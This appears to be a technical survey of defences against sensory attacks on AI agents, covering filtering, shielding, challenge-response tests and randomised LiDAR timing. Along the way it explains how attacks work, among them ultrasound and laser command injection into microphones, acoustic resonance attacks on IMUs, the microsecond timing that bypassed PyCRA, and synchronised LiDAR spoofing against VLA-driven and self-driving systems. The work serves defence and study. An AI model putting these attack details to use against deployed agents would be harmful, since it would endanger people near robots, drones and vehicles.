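# Hardware and system-level defences against sensory attacks on AI agents

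## What is a sensory attack, and where can a defence act?

A sensory attack is the deliberate manipulation of what an AI agent perceives. The agent may be a robot, a drone, a self-driving car or a program that operates a computer from screenshots. It acts on its sensor data, so an attacker who controls that data can steer the agent without breaking into its software. Such attacks are older than today's agents. Researchers have used weak radio signals to make cardiac implants withhold pacing or deliver shocks, and ultrasound to give voice assistants commands that no human could hear.

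Defences can be built into the sensor's hardware, the links that carry its data, or the system around the model. An alternative is a detector that learns from data what normal input looks like. Which of these can work depends largely on where the manipulation happens between the world and the agent's action.

### From the world to an action

A small delivery robot that drives along pavements might carry a camera, a microphone for spoken instructions, and a LiDAR, which measures distance by timing how long its laser pulses take to return. It might also carry an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which senses acceleration and rotation, and a GNSS receiver, which works out the robot's position from satellite systems such as GPS and Galileo. This example follows the rotation reading as the robot turns left at a corner.

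The turn deflects a microscopic moving structure inside the IMU. This structure is the transducer, the part of a sensor that converts a physical quantity into an electrical signal. An amplifier strengthens the signal, a filter removes frequencies outside the range of interest, and an analogue-to-digital converter samples the voltage at fixed intervals and converts each sample into a number. A modern sensor typically has these parts plus a power supply and a communication interface, according to *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a systematisation of the field for the NDSS security symposium of February 2026.

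The number travels over a data link to the robot's computer, where a program called a driver passes it on. Sensor fusion combines the number with the GNSS position and the LiDAR scans to estimate where the robot is and which way it faces. A model uses that estimate and the camera image to choose the next movement. A controller then turns that choice into motor commands and corrects them as new readings arrive.

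An attacker can interfere at almost every step. Sound at the transducer's resonant frequency makes its tiny structure vibrate as if the robot were turning. Wires in front of the amplifier pick up radio energy like antennas, and disturbances on the power line reach both the amplifier and the converter. Electromagnetic interference on a camera's cable can destroy lines of an image that the camera has already digitised correctly. After the cable, an intruder in the driver or the network can replace the sensor's readings.

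*Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2020) explains that cryptography can secure communication between digital components, but nothing authenticates the measurement itself or the analogue wiring behind it. If an attack produces a false rotation reading, an encrypted link will still transmit it unchanged.

Whether a false reading then does any harm depends on fusion, model and controller. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed attacks on autonomous vehicles and traced how errors travel through these stages. One of their cases is a phantom vehicle, which exists only in false LiDAR returns. Placing a phantom directly in front of a car is hard with current hardware, so this obvious way to force an emergency stop often fails. A phantom at medium range is easier to produce. If it persists over many frames, the tracking software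 tracks it as a real object, the prediction software projects its path into the car's, and the planner brakes.

Feedback control can also either weaken an attack or help it. Xiao and colleagues note that flight controllers tolerate most of the rapid oscillation that sound induces in a gyroscope. But a stabiliser that receives false rotation readings compensates for motion that never happened, and so shakes the object it should hold still.

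A sensory attack becomes more serious when one neural network replaces the middle of the chain. A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) writes such a model as a probability distribution π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, l), where aₜ is the action at time t, the o's are the observations so far and l is the instruction. An error in oₜ changes aₜ, which moves the robot and its camera to the wrong place, and the next observation and action start from there. Many of these models also produce a "chunk" of several future actions from a single observation. This makes motion smoother but lets one false image affect every action in the chunk. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds that an end-to-end model may expose no separate world state or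 plan, which leaves fewer places to check for an error before the robot moves.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Menace*, simulated six attacks on cameras and two on microphones against four VLA models, then tried attacks on a real robot arm. They found the models vulnerable, to a degree that depended on the task and the model's design. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) found a large difference between models when it simulated an attack that adds a second, phantom robot arm to the view. Under this attack, the open model OpenVLA completed between 1% and 7% of its tasks, depending on the task suite, while π0 completed between 25% and 61%.

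### False measurements and misleading scenes

The delivery robot faces both false-measurement attacks and scene attacks. In a false-measurement attack, the sensor reports something that is not in the scene. In a scene attack, the sensor reports correctly, but the scene contains something made to mislead the agent, such as a printed pattern or a written command.

| Sensor | False-measurement attack | Scene attack |
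|---|---|---|
| Camera | A laser saturates the image | A printed pattern hides an object from the detector; a sign carries a command |
| LiDAR | Timed laser pulses imitate returns from an object that is not there | A real object has a shape that the detector misses |
| IMU | Sound makes the transducer vibrate | None in the catalogue of Zhang and colleagues |
| GNSS receiver | Forged satellite signals shift the position | None in the same catalogue |
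| Microphone | Ultrasound carries an inaudible command | A loudspeaker plays an audible command, or a song with one hidden in it |

The right-hand column has gaps because scene attacks target the interpretation of sensor data. A model has to interpret a camera image before it is useful, but an IMU or a GNSS receiver outputs a few numbers that need little interpretation.

The distinction determines which defences can apply. A circuit that tests whether light came from the robot's own LiDAR may expose a forged pulse, but it can't help against a cardboard box whose shape misleads the robot, because the box reflects the LiDAR's own light. Lu and colleagues also point out that an attacker who injects a signal can start and stop at will, while a printed pattern stays in place, where a later inspection can find it.

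This report counts printed adversarial patches as scene attacks because the camera records a patch exactly as it was printed, so for sensor hardware it poses the same problem as a sign with a command on it. Liu and colleagues classify patches differently. They group them with corruption of the raw observation, separate from scene content that the robot perceives correctly, such as the sign. Their distinction is reasonable because the two attacks need different defences in the model. A patch exploits the model's recognition and calls for more robust perception, while a sign exploits the model's tendency to follow text and calls for rules about whose instructions count.

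In a few cases, the difference between changing the scene and falsifying the measurement is small. Projecting an image onto a wall changes the scene, since anyone can see the light there, while projecting the same image straight into the lens falsifies the measurement. Some attacks need to do both. Zhang and colleagues describe one in which a patch has no effect until sound disturbs the camera's stabiliser, so a defence against either the patch or the sound should be enough.

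### Signals a sensor was never meant to measure

The largest body of research on false-measurement attacks concerns signal injection, which uses sound, light or electromagnetic energy to make a sensor output a false measurement. Xiao and colleagues write the intended response of a sensor component as y = f(x). For example, a microphone should turn audible sound x into a recording y. Real components also respond in unintended ways, which Xiao and colleagues sort into two classes.

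An out-of-range response, f′(x), occurs when a sensor receives the kind of signal it was designed to measure, but at a strength or frequency outside its intended range. Microphones for human hearing cover roughly 20 Hz to 20 kHz, but their transducers also react to ultrasound, and distortion in the amplifier can turn suitably shaped ultrasound into what looks like recorded speech. A cross-field response, g(z), occurs when a sensor reacts to a kind of signal it was not designed to measure. Aiming laser light of varying brightness at a microphone can produce a recording of words that nobody spoke. The light causes heating, which causes movement that the microphone converts into voltage.

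Two of the mechanisms, saturation and aliasing, limit what a defence can do later in the chain. In saturation, the output stays at a constant, f′(x) = c, for every input above some maximum, so no later calculation can recover the original input. Aliasing occurs because a converter that takes fₛ samples per second cannot represent frequencies above fₛ/2. An input at a higher frequency f appears instead at |f − k·fₛ|, where k is the whole number nearest to f/fₛ. At 1,000 samples per second, for example, a vibration at 1,010 Hz produces the same samples as one at 10 Hz. Software that receives only the samples cannot distinguish the two, so the filter has to come before the converter.

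Xiao and colleagues arrange seven forms of energy (acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical) in a grid of possible conversions. A vulnerability is any path through the grid that begins with a signal an attacker can send and ends in a measurable electrical output. A designer can block a path by breaking any one of its links.

Some false measurements fall outside both classes. A forged LiDAR pulse has the wavelength, strength and timing that the sensor is designed to accept, and a forged satellite signal arrives through the antenna meant for satellite signals. Researchers call these signals in-band. Xiao and colleagues leave them out, as do Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, because in-band signals exploit no flaw in the component. They are spoofing in the plain sense, false signals that pass for genuine ones, and a better filter will not remove them.

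### What the attacker knows and can reach

Most studies of signal injection assume an attacker who never touches the victim's device. According to Xiao and colleagues, this attacker has usually studied an identical unit or its documentation, and judges success by outward signs, such as a change in an indicator light or in the machine's behaviour. Some studies also assume malware that can read the sensor.

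Attacks vary in how much the attacker must know about the target. Ultrasound attacks on microphones require almost no such knowledge, because microphones share the same flaw. To attack an IMU with sound, the attacker must know the resonant frequency of that model. Radio interference requires prior tests on the same hardware and mostly works only at close range. For patch attacks on VLA models, *Physical AI* (2026) lists access to the camera view and, in physical attacks, to the scene, but not to the training data.

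These assumptions may overstate what an attacker can do. Xiao and colleagues warn that researchers tend to choose conditions under which their attack succeeds. Zhang and colleagues counted 59 attacks on object detection or localisation and found that their designers had tested only 4 against a system that fuses several sensors. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen wrote in 2020 that open demonstrations of out-of-range and cross-field injection had all taken place in laboratories. However, Panoff, Dutta and colleagues, in *On Sensor Security in the Era of IoT and CPS*, also from 2020, link GPS spoofing and jamming to several ship collisions.

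### What a defence can do, and how to measure it

A hardware defence is a protection built into the sensor, its circuits, its packaging or the chip that receives its data, such as a filter or shielding. System-level defences use more than one component. Examples are redundant sensors, a model of how the agent moves, and limits on the agent's actions. A learned anomaly detector is a model, usually trained on normal data, that raises an alarm when an input looks unusual. It often runs in the same place as a system-level check, but it learns what counts as unusual from examples, whereas the system-level check relies on physics or on an independent measurement.

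Any of these may prevent a false reading, detect it, or recover the true one. A microphone that does not respond to ultrasound prevents an ultrasonic false command from becoming a voltage. Comparing the IMU with the LiDAR detects a conflict if the IMU reports a turn while the LiDAR shows the walls standing still. Recovery also requires a source for the true value, either a part of the signal that the attack left intact or another sensor.

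After detecting an attack, the robot has to choose how to respond. If it stops at every alarm, an attacker who can no longer steer it may still be able to strand it on the pavement.

The false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs on which a detector raises an alarm. If the delivery robot checks ten camera frames a second, even a rate of 0.1% produces 36 false alarms an hour.

Many papers instead report AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC is convenient because it needs no alarm threshold, but that also makes it misleading, since two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different false-alarm rates. Suppose detector A scores every attacked input above 90% of clean inputs and below the other 10%, while detector B scores 90% of attacked inputs above every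 clean input and the other 10% below them all. Both have an AUROC of 0.9. B can catch 90% of attacks with no false alarms, but A catches none until its false-alarm rate reaches 10%, which on the delivery robot means one false alarm a second.

A defence's coverage is the set of attack types it has some effect on, regardless of how well it works against each. Spare sensors, for example, help against a laser aimed at one camera, but Xiao and colleagues note that they fail against interference on a shared power line, which can reach all the sensors at once.

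All of these figures depend on the attacker. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to pass it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, sets the usual standard for testing against such an attacker. The tester builds the attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it, and respects only the stated limits on the attacker's powers. The study also recommends scoring a defence against the best attack for each input. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the inputs, the defence stops half the attempts in each separate test, but an attacker who picks the right attack for each input always succeeds.

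*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls tests against attackers who do not adapt "of very limited utility". In 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, on Google's defence of its own models, found that many academic evaluations still relied on them. A high detection rate from such a test is best read as an upper limit on what the defence will achieve once attackers have studied it.

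## Can a sensor be built to ignore signals it was not meant to measure?

Designers can weaken nearly every unintended sensor response that researchers have exploited, but they can rarely remove one completely, and each remedy makes the sensor less sensitive, larger or more expensive. Xiao and colleagues think eliminating every imperfection is impractical and advise designers to concentrate on those an attacker could plausibly use. Ordinary radio interference, for example, rarely affects the microscopic structures inside a motion sensor, probably because they are far too small to act as antennas for it.

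Remedies of this kind do not depend on secrecy. A filter that cuts a signal to a hundredth of its strength still does so when the attacker knows about it. That knowledge only helps the attacker work out how much more power to use, or which other frequency or route to try. A filter also raises no false alarms, because it weakens signals without reporting attacks.

### Filtering before the converter

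Suppose the delivery robot's IMU takes 1,000 samples a second, and sound makes its transducer vibrate at 5,003 Hz. In the aliasing formula |f − k·fₛ|, k is 5, so the vibration appears in the data at |5,003 − 5 × 1,000| = 3 Hz. Between one sample and the next, the vibration completes 5.003 cycles. The five whole cycles leave no trace, because the vibration is back where it started. Only the extra 0.003 of a cycle shows, and over 1,000 samples these fractions add up to three cycles. For sample number n:

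cos(2π · 5,003 · n/1,000) = cos(2π · 5n + 2π · 3n/1,000) = cos(2π · 3n/1,000)

After the converter, real swaying three times a second would give the same numbers as the 5,003 Hz vibration, so a filter there could not remove one without the other. Before the converter, the vibration is still at 5,003 Hz, far above the highest frequency the converter can represent, 500 Hz. A low-pass filter, which passes slow changes and blocks fast ones, can remove the vibration at that stage and keep the swaying.

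A filter only weakens the unwanted signal, because no real filter goes from passing everything to blocking everything at a single frequency. The simplest low-pass filter, with its cutoff at 500 Hz, still passes about a tenth of the amplitude at 5,003 Hz. Two of them in series pass about a hundredth. An attacker who can shake the transducer hard enough can still get some of the signal through.

In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017) proposed another defence, which is to wait a random time before each sample, anywhere from zero to one full cycle of the unwanted vibration (0.2 milliseconds in the example). Each sample then catches the vibration at a random point in its cycle, so the false 3 Hz wave becomes noise that is positive as often as negative, and averaging shrinks it. Averaging 50 samples leaves a typical error of about a tenth of the vibration's amplitude. The sensor can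 still measure real swaying because it hardly changes in 0.2 milliseconds. However, the sensor responds more slowly, since 50 samples take 50 milliseconds to collect.

A variant takes two samples half a vibration cycle apart and averages them. The vibration has opposite values at those two moments, so it cancels out. This works only near the frequency the designer planned for, but sound at other frequencies barely moves the transducer.

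### Accelerometers that respond to sound

*WALNUT* studied accelerometers that sense motion through the displacement of a tiny mass on springs. The mass has a resonant frequency, and even weak pushes repeated at that frequency build up a large movement. The researchers put two units of each of 20 models from five manufacturers in a sound-isolated chamber and played tones across a wide range of frequencies. They counted a sensor as responding if its readings at rest shifted or fluctuated by at least 0.1 g, a tenth of the acceleration due to gravity.

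Fifteen models (75%) gave fluctuating false readings and 13 (65%) gave steady ones. Many did both, and only three showed no response. Those three were all automotive parts from one manufacturer, and most of the unaffected sensors were larger than the others. The two units of each model always behaved alike, so an attacker can practise on a bought copy, but a manufacturer can also learn a good deal from testing a few units.

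Trippel and colleagues traced the fluctuating readings to weak filters. Most of the models took fewer than 1,500 samples a second, so they could not represent anything above 750 Hz, while most of the resonances lay above 2,500 Hz. A filter could have cut off between those two frequencies, but the filters in the affected models let part of the resonance through to the converter. If the vibration is an exact multiple of the sampling rate, it aliases to 0 Hz and appears as a constant false acceleration. The researchers could hold such a reading for a second or two on sensors whose converters had inaccurate timing, and for up to 30 seconds on some with accurate timing. Random sampling deliberately introduces this kind of timing error.

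The steady false readings came from the amplifier. Sound at the resonant frequency can push the signal beyond the amplifier's range, and the amplifier then cuts off the peaks. If it cuts the top and bottom unequally, the signal's average shifts. For example, a sine wave that swings between −2 and +2 averages zero, but if the amplifier cuts it off at +1, the average falls to about −0.22. A low-pass filter after the amplifier doesn't remove this offset, because the filter blocks only high frequencies and the offset is constant. Sampling at random times doesn't help either, because the offset is present whenever a sample is taken.

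Each hardware remedy gives something up:

- A lower filter cutoff loses fast vibrations that the sensor might need to measure.
- A sharper filter needs more components.
- Stiffer springs move the resonance further from the working band but make the sensor less sensitive.
- An amplifier with a wider range takes more power and chip area. A second filter in front of the amplifier avoids some of that, at the cost of extra parts.
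- Foam around the chip damps the sound before it arrives, if there is space for foam.

A product's case is not a reliable substitute for foam. One accelerometer model gave false readings of up to 1.9 g on its own, 2 g inside one phone and 0.4 g inside another.

The two sampling methods cost much less. Both reduced a false square wave that the researchers had injected into two accelerometers. But the methods require the device's software to control the converter, and 17 of the 20 models were digital, with the converter inside the chip, so a phone or robot maker can't add the defence to those models simply by issuing an update.

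Random timing may offer only limited protection against an adaptive attacker. *Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks* (Jiang, Long and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 80 publications, rates varied sampling times as only moderately robust because attackers have found ways to synchronise with sequences that are only pseudo-random.

The weakness that *WALNUT* measured almost ten years ago persists. *Siren Song* (2025) reports successful acoustic attacks on accelerometers in extended-reality headsets. In *Banshee* (2026), Li, Brewington and colleagues studied gyroscopes in the gimbals of two commercial drones, the motorised mounts that keep their cameras steady. They ran 110 physical trials on one of the drones, using sound to disturb the gimbal while software tracked a person. The software lost the person or switched to someone else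 in 95.5% of the trials.

Only ten of the trials behind that figure took place in flight, with the sound source attached to the drone, and eight of those succeeded. In the trials where the sound source did not touch the drone, the drone sat on a platform with a loudspeaker about ten centimetres below the gimbal. *Banshee* is good evidence that current parts still respond to sound, but much weaker evidence that someone on the ground could disturb a passing drone.

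### Microphones that respond to ultrasound and light

A real amplifier multiplies its input by a constant, as an ideal one would, but also adds a small amount of the input squared, so its output is y = a₁x + a₂x². If x contains two ultrasonic tones, at 30 and 31 kHz, the squared term creates a tone at the difference between their frequencies, 1 kHz, which is in the middle of the range of speech. No filter can then separate the false tone from a voice at the same frequency.

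A more linear amplifier, with a smaller a₂, produces a proportionally weaker false tone. Keeping ultrasound out of the amplifier is more effective because the false tone depends on the square of the input, so cutting the ultrasound to a tenth cuts the false tone to a hundredth. Researchers who demonstrated inaudible commands in 2017 therefore suggested microphones that do not respond to ultrasound.

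Later devices do not seem to have solved the problem. Xiao and colleagues still describe this non-linearity as impossible to eliminate. Ning, Wang and Tang (2025) provide more direct evidence in *MetaGuardian*, where they tested an add-on filter on five phones and four smart speakers, including the iPhone 16 Pro, the Pixel 8 Pro and the fifth-generation Echo Dot.

The filter is a 3D-printed piece of resin that sits over the microphone and needs no power. Small cavities inside it resonate with ultrasound and absorb its energy. A cavity's resonant frequency is f₀ = v/(4(h + r)), where v is the speed of sound, h the cavity's depth and r the radius of its neck. To absorb 25 kHz, h and r must total about 3.4 millimetres. One cavity covers a band only 1 to 2 kHz wide, so blocking everything from 16 to 40 kHz would ordinarily take about 13 of them. Ning and colleagues placed three cavities 0.1 millimetres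 apart, close enough to alter each other's resonance, and covered the whole band in less than a cubic centimetre.

The filter was tested against three kinds of ultrasonic attack, 30 times each. It stopped every attempt at the distances over which earlier studies had reported success, and more than 93% from half a metre. The devices still recognised all the ordinary commands in the test, from synthetic voices and from 20 volunteers. A few attacks got through at close range, so at least some of these recent microphones must still turn ultrasound into commands.

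The same piece of resin also amplifies sound between 2 and 4 kHz, which garbles commands hidden in music or speech. It stopped more than 97% of those from ten centimetres away. This is unusual, because sensor hardware can seldom do anything about scene attacks such as a command hidden in a song. But the five attacks tested came from earlier studies and were not designed to get past the filter. The filter's response is fixed and anyone can measure it, so an adaptive attacker could design a song that still works after passing through it. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed bands are vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

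*Light Commands* (2020) found that laser light both acts electrically on a microphone's chip and moves its diaphragm. When the researchers covered the chip with opaque epoxy, they blocked only the electrical effect. The diaphragm can't be sealed in epoxy because it has to move with sound. Xiao and colleagues give the attack's range as 25 metres, while *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (2023) gives it as up to 100 metres.

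An opaque barrier with a bent path through it lets sound reach a microphone but blocks a laser beam, which cannot follow the bends. The *MetaGuardian* resin is such a barrier. A light sensor behind it detected nothing from a laser pointer at any of five angles. Ning and colleagues measured only light and did not try to inject commands, but a beam that doesn't reach the microphone has no obvious way to affect it.

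A filter over the microphone's opening does not block every attack. *SUAD* (2025) explores ultrasonic commands that travel through solid material, such as the surface a phone is lying on, and so can bypass the filter. Radio interference can create false audio in the wiring behind the microphone, and Ning and colleagues say their filter offers no protection against it.

### Wires and power supplies

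A wire picks up radio energy most efficiently when its length is near a quarter of the wavelength. Shielding surrounds the wire or circuit with conducting material that reflects or absorbs the energy. Jiang and colleagues rate the robustness of shielding as low because a shield might cut the incoming power by a factor of 10,000, but an attacker can compensate by transmitting 10,000 times more power.

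The shield also shortens an attack's range about a hundredfold, because radio power in open space falls with the square of distance. An attacker who could have worked from ten metres away must come within roughly ten centimetres or use a far more powerful transmitter. This is a real gain for a robot on a public pavement, although it would help little if strangers can touch the robot.

A differential input carries the signal on two wires, as +V on one and −V on the other, and the receiver subtracts the second from the first. Interference n that reaches both wires equally cancels out: (V + n) − (−V + n) = 2V. If the wires pick up slightly different amounts, n₁ and n₂, the difference n₁ − n₂ remains. Twisting the wires together helps keep the two amounts equal. Attackers have learned to produce the difference deliberately, which is why Jiang and colleagues give this defence only a moderate rating.

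Replacing the cable with an optical fibre removes the antenna. Jiang and colleagues rate this highly, but it is expensive, and the circuits at either end of the fibre are still electrical.

Interference that arrives through the power supply fades less along the cable than it would through the air, and Xiao and colleagues list attacks that worked from more than ten metres away. A regulator usually sits between the supply and the sensor and holds the voltage steady. How well it keeps supply fluctuations out of the sensor's circuits is called its power-supply rejection, which designers can improve by changing the regulator's internal structure. Rejection generally gets worse as frequency rises, so a regulator that smooths out slow ripples may still pass fast interference.

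### Why passing interference tests did not protect LiDARs

Manufacturers already shield and filter most electronics because regulators require electromagnetic compatibility (EMC) tests. These tests check that a device neither causes too much interference nor fails when exposed to ordinary amounts of it, so passing them does not show that the device would resist a deliberate attack.

*PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested that expectation on five commercial LiDARs. The researchers say such products undergo rigorous EMC testing before shipment. They directed radio signals at each LiDAR from 30 centimetres away. All five lost measured points, and two lost every point in the scene. Four reported wrong distances, and two shut down and needed a manual restart. In further tests on two of the models, the researchers created false points in the shape of a pedestrian.

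Some of the damage came from the LiDARs' own safety functions. A LiDAR monitors its temperature, voltages and motor speed, and it discards data or switches off when these look dangerous. In one model, interference made a temperature reading of about 40 °C swing between −200 and 150 °C. To test whether such faults had removed the points, Jin and colleagues slowly weakened the interference. At some frequencies the points returned gradually, as they would if the interference had been swamping the light receiver. At others they came back all at once, when the monitoring system stopped detecting a fault. Designers therefore need to shield the light receiver and also the temperature sensor, even though the temperature sensor plays no part in measuring distance.

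The attack also worked outdoors against one older model, where it could hide a car from the detection software from up to 5.5 metres away. With the LiDAR on a car moving at under 10 km/h, it hid the target in 87% of frames when the attacker followed behind and 84% when the attacker stood at the roadside. Forced shutdown worked only from half a metre away or less. The researchers did not attack a complete commercial self-driving car, where other sensors and safety systems might have limited the effect.

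There are two reasons why EMC tests did not prevent this. According to Xiao and colleagues, the tests cover only certain frequency ranges, whereas an attacker can search for whichever frequency a device handles worst. The tests are also meant for accidental interference, not deliberate attacks. Jiang and colleagues argue that good EMC engineering balances protection from accidental interference against cost and size, and knowingly leaves some parts of a circuit less protected than others. They therefore reject the common view that attacks succeed because manufacturers do EMC badly.

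Better hardware still helped. One of the five LiDARs showed no distance errors, which Jin and colleagues attribute to better protection of its receiver. Only the older designs shut down. Jin and colleagues recommend stronger shielding, differential circuits, filters and stricter standards. To be useful, a standard would have to require testers to search for the frequencies at which each device is most vulnerable, as an attacker would, and to test the monitoring sensors as well as the main one.

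### Costs and limits

A sensor has to stay open to what it measures. A microphone needs a hole for sound and a LiDAR needs a window for light, so a sealed metal box would protect either one but also stop it from working. Filters pose a similar problem because they can block frequencies that the device needs. The *MetaGuardian* filter may disable functions that rely on ultrasound, such as detecting gestures or a nearby hand. If the delivery robot used its accelerometer to detect a failing wheel bearing, a filter with a lower cutoff might remove the vibration that reveals the fault.

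Most of these remedies are also impractical for devices already in use. The amplifier and filter are usually inside a sealed chip, so replacing them means replacing the sensor. Li, Brewington and colleagues expect acoustic isolation and better converters to be practical mainly in future drones, because fitting them can require redesigning the gimbal. Add-on filters and foam can be fitted to existing devices, and random sampling can be added where software controls the converter.

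The protection that many of the remedies give is also hard to estimate. Jiang and colleagues count more than 70 papers on electromagnetic attacks since 2013, most of which mention defences briefly at the end without building or testing them. These proposals rest on the well-understood physics of filters and shields, but a short stretch of exposed wire can undo a good filter, and only a test of the finished device would reveal the flaw.

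None of these remedies can remove interference inside the sensor's working band, such as a forged LiDAR pulse. If sound shakes an accelerometer's mass at 3 Hz, a filter that removed the false signal would also remove real motion at 3 Hz. The sensor then needs a way to test where the signal came from.

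## Can a sensor test whether a signal is genuine?

A sensor can test where a signal came from if genuine signals depend on a secret that an attacker cannot predict in time. Some commercial LiDARs already contain such a test, although their manufacturers added it for another reason. These tests reject simple forgeries well, but attackers have defeated several of them by reacting very quickly or by sending so many false signals that some are bound to pass.

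An electronic door lock uses a similar idea. The lock sends a random number, and the card computes a reply from that number and a secret key. A wall has no key, so it cannot return such a reply to a sensor measuring its distance. *Sampling Race* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2016) describes two further obstacles: the sensor cannot work out the right reply in advance, and the attacker also receives the sensor's signal.

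An active sensor, one that sends out energy and measures what comes back, can vary its emission at random. A reflection from a real object, such as a wall, carries the same variation. An attacker has to guess the variation, copy it quickly enough, or send signals that fit every possibility. Neither a digital signature on the finished reading nor an encrypted link can replace this test.

### Falling silent at random moments

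The simplest variation is for the sensor to send no signal, which is the basis of PyCRA (physical challenge-response authentication). PyCRA was first published in 2015, and *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes it at length.

Suppose the delivery robot detects kerbs with a small infrared lamp and a receiver that measures the reflected light. The robot switches the lamp off at random moments, when it should measure only background light. If it still measures a strong signal, the signal must come from another source, and the robot raises an alarm. The test works whether the false signal is light entering the receiver or radio energy in the wire behind it. However, a harmless source, such as another delivery robot's lamp, can also set off the alarm.

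Shoukry and colleagues tried PyCRA on magnetic sensors like those that measure wheel speed in cars, and on RFID tags, the radio-read chips found in many access cards. It detected attacks on both. However, each silence interrupts the measurement, so frequent tests leave less time for sensing.

The moment when the lamp will go dark is secret only until it happens, and an attacker monitoring the lamp can then stop sending as well. Shin and colleagues used cheap electronics to bypass the test completely in this way. They attacked a copy of PyCRA that they had built into a drop counter, which monitors a medical infusion pump by shining infrared light across the falling drops.

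According to KAIST's summary of *Sampling Race*, the original PyCRA took 200,000 samples a second, or one every 5 microseconds, but the attacker needed only 2.8 microseconds to detect that the lamp had gone dark and stop sending. If the lamp goes dark just after one sample, the false signal stops 2.2 microseconds before the next. The sensor then detects no signal, as expected with the lamp off, and raises no alarm.

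Faster sampling would help up to a point. A sensor that sampled every microsecond would have caught this attacker, but attackers can use faster electronics too. A real receiver also takes a little time to settle after the light stops, so a very early sample still contains some of the genuine signal. PyCRA adds a "confusion phase", a period of weak signal that makes the start of a silence harder to notice. According to KAIST, the attack still works if the attacker can detect the drop and react within one sampling interval.

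Shin and colleagues concluded in 2016 that no robust defence existed for active sensors in general. However, their attack requires equipment that can pick up the sensor's emission and respond within microseconds, so PyCRA still detects an attacker who transmits without monitoring the sensor. One remedy in the KAIST summary is to shield the emitter, the receiver and the measured object from outside signals. This might work for a drop counter, but a robot on a street can't shield the surroundings that its distance sensor measures.

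### Testing sensors that only receive

Microphones and thermometers have no lamp to switch off. In *Detection of Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Sensor Systems*, Zhang and Rasmussen (2020) proposed switching off the sensor itself. An unpowered sensor's output should be flat, so any disturbance that still appears on the wire to the processor must have entered from outside, as radio interference does.

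Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Embedded Systems* (2022), develops the method. The processor generates a secret random string of n bits and switches the sensor on and off accordingly. For each bit, the sensor is on for half of a short period and off for the other half, and the bit determines the order. The processor takes one sample in each half. If the measured quantity stays constant and nobody interferes, all the "on" samples agree and all the "off" samples are zero.

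Suppose a temperature sensor outputs 2.0 volts and an attacker wants the processor to read 2.3. The attacker has to add 0.3 volts to every "on" sample and nothing to any "off" sample. One mistake either puts a voltage on an "off" sample or makes an "on" sample differ from the others. The attacker must therefore guess all n bits of the on/off pattern correctly. The chance of that is 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1 in 16 for four bits and about 1 in a million for 20.

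The calculation ignores noise, which forces the processor to tolerate small differences. It also assumes, as Zhang does, that the attacker learns nothing about the bits. Xiao and colleagues point out that wires in a device can act as transmitting antennas and leak internal signals. If the switching pattern leaked, an attacker might be able to follow it as Shin and colleagues followed PyCRA's lamp. Anyone testing a finished product would need to check for such a leak.

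The measured quantity must also stay constant while the processor works through the string. Room temperature barely changes in a hundredth of a second, but sound changes faster, so Zhang adapted the test for changing signals, which made it somewhat less secure. Zhang built the method into an off-the-shelf microphone system and a temperature sensor system and showed that it could detect injected signals in both.

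Switching the sensor off reveals only interference that enters the signal path after the sensor. If ultrasound shakes a microphone's diaphragm, switching off the microphone removes the false sound along with the true sound, so every "off" sample is zero. An attack that uses sound to shake the transducer in the robot's IMU would go undetected for the same reason.

A matched dummy circuit can detect interference without interrupting the measurement. The dummy has the same wiring and amplifier as the sensor but does not respond to what the sensor measures. For a pressure sensor, it could be an identical circuit sealed off from the pressure. If s is the true signal and interference adds n to both circuits, the sensor outputs s + n and the dummy outputs n. A nonzero dummy output reveals the attack, and subtracting it from the sensor's output recovers s.

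This method needs no secret, but the two circuits have to respond to interference in the same way. As in a differential input, any mismatch leaves an error after subtraction. The circuits can't occupy the same place, so an adaptive attacker could search for a frequency or direction that affects them differently. Subtraction also fails if the interference saturates the sensor's amplifier, although the dummy may still reveal the attack.

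### Random timing in LiDARs

A LiDAR sends out a pulse of light and calculates an object's distance from the time t that the echo takes to return. The distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds means the object is 30 metres away. A basic LiDAR accepts as an echo any light of the right wavelength that arrives while the receiver is waiting. An attacker who controls when a false pulse arrives therefore controls the distance the LiDAR reports.

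Many older LiDARs fire on a predictable schedule. In a synchronised attack, the attacker detects the LiDAR's laser, works out where it will measure next, and times false pulses to form an object. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, used this attack to make an older LiDAR on a car travelling at 60 km/h detect a false wall. They injected about 1,000 points on average when the car was 20 to 30 metres from the wall. In a separate test at up to 15 km/h, a car driven by Autoware, an open-source driving program, stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

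Newer LiDARs commonly vary the timing of each pulse at random. The LiDAR records when it fires, so its own measurements stay correct, but an attacker can no longer predict when to send a false pulse. A false pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds early or late creates a point 15 metres from where the attacker intended, and the false points no longer form an object. Sato and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to synchronise an attack with these devices.

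Randomly timing a LiDAR's pulses does not stop a relay, because a relay copies each pulse it receives and doesn't need to predict when the next will come. But the copy cannot arrive sooner than an echo from the attacker's position would, so the false object cannot appear closer than the attacker. This makes relays less useful for forcing a car to brake.

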